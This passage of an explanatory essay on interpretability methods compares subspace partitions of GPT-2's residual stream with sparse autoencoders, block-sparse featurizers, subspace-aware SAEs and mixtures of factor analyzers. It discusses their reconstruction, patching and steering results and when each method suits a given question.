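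With a partition, we can change the previous token by replacing the contents of its subspace. Writing in "Mary" removes "John" because both are values of the same coordinates, and the same operation works for any other pair of tokens. How well this works depends on the quality of the partition. NDM put nearly all of the previous token's effect in one subspace but split the repeated name among several, so changing that name would take several patches.

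### What each method gives up

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained several SAEs on GPT-2 Small in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, and we can use their numbers as typical values.

| | Partition (NDM) | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Units at one layer | 11 to 13 | 24,576 |
| Units active for one token | All | About 120 |
| Reconstruction of the activation | Exact | Approximate |
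| Angles between units | Right angles | Any |
| What a unit stands for | A type of information | A specific value |
| Circuits built from the units | The same for all inputs | Specific to one input |

The reconstruction error looks small. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and scored the model's predictions on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting the activation and 100% is the result of leaving it unchanged. Their best SAE scored 99.7%. Anyone tracing a computation through an SAE still has to account for the part it leaves out. A partition leaves nothing out, but some of the activation ends up in subspaces that nobody can interpret, such as four of the 13 after layer 9.

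An SAE feature is absent when its coefficient is zero, but a subspace has no such signal, because it nearly always contains a nonzero vector, even when its variable has no value. The induction subspace, for example, contains one even when the text has nothing to copy. One therefore has to learn what each subspace contains when its variable has no value. This can be confusing, as with the repetition subspace after layer 4, which seems to represent the current token by default.

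Huang and Hahn expect a single SAE feature to be about as easy to interpret as a single preimage. The partition saves work because we can guess what a whole subspace is for from a few preimages, whereas we have to inspect an SAE's features one by one. But the label "previous token" doesn't identify the token, so we still have to read the value inside the subspace. With an SAE, we can read the token directly if the dictionary has a feature for it. Often it won't, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a dictionary of 24,576 features can't have one for every possible previous token even if it represented nothing else.

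The most basic limitation of a partition is that its subspaces have only $d$ dimensions between them. Engels and colleagues hypothesize that an activation is a sum of low-dimensional features, that there are far more than $d$ of these features, with most inactive at any moment, and that they lie in nearly but not exactly orthogonal subspaces. If they are right, no partition can give every feature its own subspace. A partition of GPT-2 Small's residual stream can hold at most 384 two-dimensional features, such as the circles for days and months. NDM's subspaces are much coarser, since it starts with 24 blocks and only merges them. A dictionary can have a unit for a particular chess opening, which a partition would at best represent as one region of the topic subspace.

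### Circuits built from subspaces

Coarse units are better for describing how the whole model works. In a circuit made of SAE features, the connections depend on which features are active, so each text gives a different circuit. Building one usually also requires replacing activations or MLP layers with approximate reconstructions. Huang and Hahn propose using subspaces as the units instead and reading the connections from the model's weights.

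To see how this would work, take an attention head that computes its query (the vector it uses to decide where to attend) as $W_Q h$. Since $h$ is the sum of its parts in the subspaces,

$$W_Q h = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(W_Q R_s^\top\big)\, \hat h^{(s)}.$$

The matrix $W_Q R_s^\top$ depends only on the model and the partition. If it is close to zero, the contents of subspace $s$ can barely affect the query on any input. Similar products show which subspaces the head's keys and values read from, and multiplying the head's output matrix by $R_s$ shows how strongly the head can write to subspace $s$. Doing this for every head and MLP layer would link the subspaces of one layer to those of the next. Huang and Hahn hope that such circuits will eventually lead to descriptions resembling source code, with subspaces as the variables.

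They have not yet built a map of the connections between subspaces, and I see two difficulties. The weights show which subspaces a head can read, but where it attends and what the MLP layers do still depend on the input, so the map would show possible connections without fully explaining the model's computation. And if a subspace holds different kinds of information in different texts, its connections will be hard to interpret even if they are correct.

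### Building subspaces from SAE features

One can also try to recover the missing structure from an existing SAE. Engels and colleagues argued that features belonging together should have similar directions. Suppose the model represents something as a point on a circle. The SAE is more likely to learn many directions in the circle's plane, each covering a narrow range of angles, than just the two needed to span it. With only two, both would usually be active at once, which SAE training penalizes. Neighboring directions are similar, so a clustering algorithm can group them. In GPT-2, this method found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century.

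Huang and Hahn extended it to produce a full partition:

1. Cluster the SAE's features by cosine similarity, and put the clusters in order, either by the average similarity within each or by size.
2. Take the first cluster and rebuild the activations using only its features.
3. Remove whatever lies along directions that earlier clusters have taken. If the columns of $C$ are those directions and the columns of $X$ are the rebuilt activations, this gives $\hat X = X - CC^\top X$.
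4. Find the main directions of $\hat X$, keep those above a chosen strength, and make them a new subspace.
5. Repeat with the next cluster until all $d$ dimensions are in use. If the clusters run out first, fill up the matrix with the remaining directions.

The order of the clusters matters because of step 3. Suppose cluster A varies along $(1, 0)$ and cluster B along $(0.5, 0.87)$, which is 60 degrees away. If A comes first, it keeps its direction and B is assigned $(0, 1)$. If B comes first, it keeps its direction and A is assigned $(0.87, -0.5)$. In both cases, the second cluster's assigned direction is 30 degrees from the one it varies along, and a quarter of its variance falls in the first cluster's subspace. With dozens of clusters, the last ones can only be assigned directions orthogonal to all the earlier subspaces.

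Neither order was consistently better in the patching tests on GPT-2 Small. With 10 clusters, ordering by average similarity scored 0.56 and ordering by size scored 0.49. With 100 clusters, the scores were 0.45 and 0.56 respectively. Ordering the 100 clusters by size also produced fewer subspaces, about 11 per layer instead of about 25, presumably because the largest clusters took many dimensions first. NDM scored 0.71, and it avoids this problem because it adjusts all its subspaces together.

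Similar directions are also an unreliable sign that features belong together. Three mutually exclusive features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, as in the toy networks, which gives them cosine similarities of $-0.5$. Clustering by similarity would tend to separate these features, though a partition should group them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that similarity may not be enough. They instead used the Ising model, a physics model of interacting magnets, to find features that are active together unusually often or rarely. This recovered the true groups on artificial data.

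This approach could in principle discover that "previous token is John" excludes "previous token is Mary", but it would take a lot of text. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 1,000 coincide about once in a million tokens, so several million tokens are needed to tell whether features this rare exclude each other.

Methods that rely on joint activity can also mistake separate features that often occur together, as many do in real text, for parts of one feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) show this with artificial data in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They placed 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and added four at a time. A single SAE feature recovered on average 36% of the variance of the true feature it matched best. Two methods that group SAE features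 after training, using how they fire, raised this to 60% and 65%. When the true features tended to occur together, the figures fell to 41% and 59% because the methods grouped separate features together.

### A preimage as a one-feature dictionary

We can also combine the two approaches in the opposite order, by partitioning first and then training an SAE inside one subspace. If only one feature can be active at a time, the SAE reconstructs each activation as a multiple of a single direction, and the best direction is the one at the smallest angle to the activation. Huang and Hahn therefore expect the learned features to sit at the centers of clusters. We would interpret such a feature by finding texts whose activations point in nearly the same direction. A preimage search does this with a recorded activation in place of the learned feature, so Huang and Hahn describe it as a "parameter-free"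 SAE with one active feature.

The analogy depends on each subspace holding one value at a time. It fails, for example, at the token after "copyrighted work", where the previous-token subspace seemed to hold both words. An SAE limited to one active feature would need a separate feature for the pair. A search also handles gradual variation better, because it can start from any position in the text, whereas an SAE would have to divide the position subspace into a fixed number of stretches.

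### Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Several designs from 2026 keep the large, sparsely used dictionary but replace its directions with small subspaces. The AI company Goodfire developed one family, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call block-sparse featurizers. They model an activation as

$$h \approx \sum_{g \in A} D_g z_g,$$

where $A$ is the set of active blocks, the columns of $D_g$ span block $g$, and $z_g$ is the position within it. In the simplest version, an encoder computes a candidate $z_g$ for every block, keeps the $k$ longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows which variety of the concept it is.

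In an ordinary SAE, each block has one dimension. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that larger blocks stay whole only because the method selects all their coordinates at once. If it could select them separately, a block would split into ordinary one-dimensional features.

The blocks don't have to be orthogonal to each other, even in one variant that makes the directions inside each block orthogonal. Their dimensions can add up to far more than $d$, because only the few blocks active at one time need to fit in the space together.

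On artificial data made by adding known shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of a shape's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an SAE. For the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues measured the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest bits, partly because naming a block takes fewer bits than naming each of its directions. For example, picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while picking 30 directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks allowed 16 dimensions effectively used only about three.

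If language models have concepts of a similar size, NDM's 32-dimensional starting blocks are far too big to isolate them. But these results all come from vision models. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the low dimension may just reflect the three-dimensional scenes in images. They also doubt that block sparsity suits every domain.

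Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks recovered 77% of a feature's variance on their data, whether or not features tended to occur together. But the blocks split some features into two nearly orthogonal halves, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. NDM, which may have split local context in a similar way, has a merging step that can reunite such pieces. Jerpelea and Ananthram instead changed the selection rule so that overlapping blocks compete to represent an activation, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. They could not get blocks of different sizes to work. Larger blocks tended to have longer vectors and were selected too often, and every adjustment they tried either overcorrected or failed in another way.

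### The same idea in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi built a similar design for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, and gave a mathematical reason to prefer it. Suppose a feature occupies $m$ dimensions and an SAE may use only $k < m$ directions at a time to represent it. If the feature can point in a wide enough range of directions, the number of dictionary directions needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ is at least proportional to

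$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the feature's strength. With $m = 3$ and $k = 1$, halving the error quadruples this minimum. A group of three directions that are always available together represents the feature exactly.

The encoder keeps the groups with the longest vectors, much like a block-sparse featurizer. A penalty on each group's reconstruction map also discourages the group from using more dimensions than it needs. In a test with known features, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the correct value of 1. The theory assumes that the features' subspaces are nearly orthogonal, but training doesn't enforce this.

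For GPT-2 Small, they used 4,096 groups of six dimensions with 20 active at a time, matching the size and sparsity of their SAEs. In a test similar to the John and Mary problem, they took ten families of words, such as weekdays or countries, and picked the group that best detected each family. They then trained a classifier to identify which member was present from that group's coordinates. The classifier was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best SAE using up to six features. A group can therefore hold both the type of information and its value, as a subspace in a partition does, but for a much narrower type. One group covers days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

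Using groups lowered the reconstruction score to 98.7%. A language model's explanations of what activates a group were also less accurate than its explanations of SAE features (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%), which is unsurprising because one sentence has to cover a group's several related values.

Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral-7B, using prompts where the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the part of the activation in the selected group's subspace lowered this to 40.9%, while control interventions left it at 84.7% or more. The model clearly uses what is in that subspace, but it probably has information about months elsewhere too, since the probability didn't fall to near zero.

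### One region at a time

Shafran and colleagues use regions that compromise between a partition and an overcomplete dictionary in a different way. Their mixture of factor analyzers adjusts each region's center and subspace to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, it computes the probability that each region produced it, with the probabilities adding up to 1. With 32,000 regions, the 10-dimensional subspaces total 320,000 dimensions, far more than either model's residual stream has.

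Fel and colleagues object that this describes a choice between alternatives rather than a sum. If two independent features are both present, the activation is their sum, which need not lie in either feature's subspace. Splitting the probability equally between two regions doesn't help, because it gives an average instead of a sum. On their artificial data, the method recovered only 38% of a feature's variance. This rose to 88% when they kept the learned subspaces but added the contributions, so the method had mostly found the right subspaces but combined them wrongly. They built those data as sums, so the test shows how the method performs if activations are sums but doesn't establish that a language model's activations are sums.

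Shafran and colleagues tested their method on language models by checking whether changing a few selected components would change a variable such as the continent the model assigns to a city. They used labeled examples to select the components for both their method and SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 85.7% on continents, compared with 71.7% for SAE features and 84.2% for distributed alignment search. For the variable that points to the right option in a multiple-choice question, the scores were 80.2%, 64.9% and 92.0%, respectively. Using only the centers of the method's regions made no difference for continents but cut the multiple-choice score to 39%. Some variables therefore determine which region an activation is in, while others show up only as variation inside a region.

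Moving an activation toward a region's center also steered the text toward a theme more effectively than adding an SAE feature in most of the tests. But the move changes the entire activation, including its information about the previous token and the position. Patching one subspace of a partition leaves the others unchanged.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Subspaces orthogonal to each other | Total dimensions can exceed $d$ | Active at once |
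|---|---|---|---|
| Partition (NDM) | Yes | No | All |
| Block-sparse featurizer | No | Yes | A few |
| Subspace-aware SAE | No, but theory assumes nearly | Yes | A few |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | No | Yes | Mostly one |

### Matching the tool to the question

A partition works best for questions about types of information. If you want to know whether a head uses position or the previous token, or to replace one variable while keeping everything else fixed, you need units that stay the same across inputs and together account for the whole activation. A partition also suits someone starting on an unfamiliar layer, because a dozen subspaces are few enough to read through.

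An SAE is better for specific, rare concepts. To find every text where a model represents a particular chess opening, or to check whether a concept is present at all, you want a unit that is inactive otherwise. The blocks and groups are better if the concept has internal structure, such as the order of the months, and you want to see or change where the model's representation falls within that structure. Regions are useful for sorting tokens by context and for steering toward a broad theme. The multiple-choice result suggests that a supervised search is still hard to outperform if you already know which variable you want and have labeled examples.

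To trace how a language model handles several variables at once, I would start with a partition and then train a small dictionary inside any subspace whose values matter. None of the published comparisons above tests NDM against the block or region methods, so I base this preference on the methods' structure. A first comparison should be easy to run because Dalili and Mahdavi trained their GPT-2 groups at the same point in the residual stream where Huang and Hahn patched the position of the repeated name, and both pairs have released their code.
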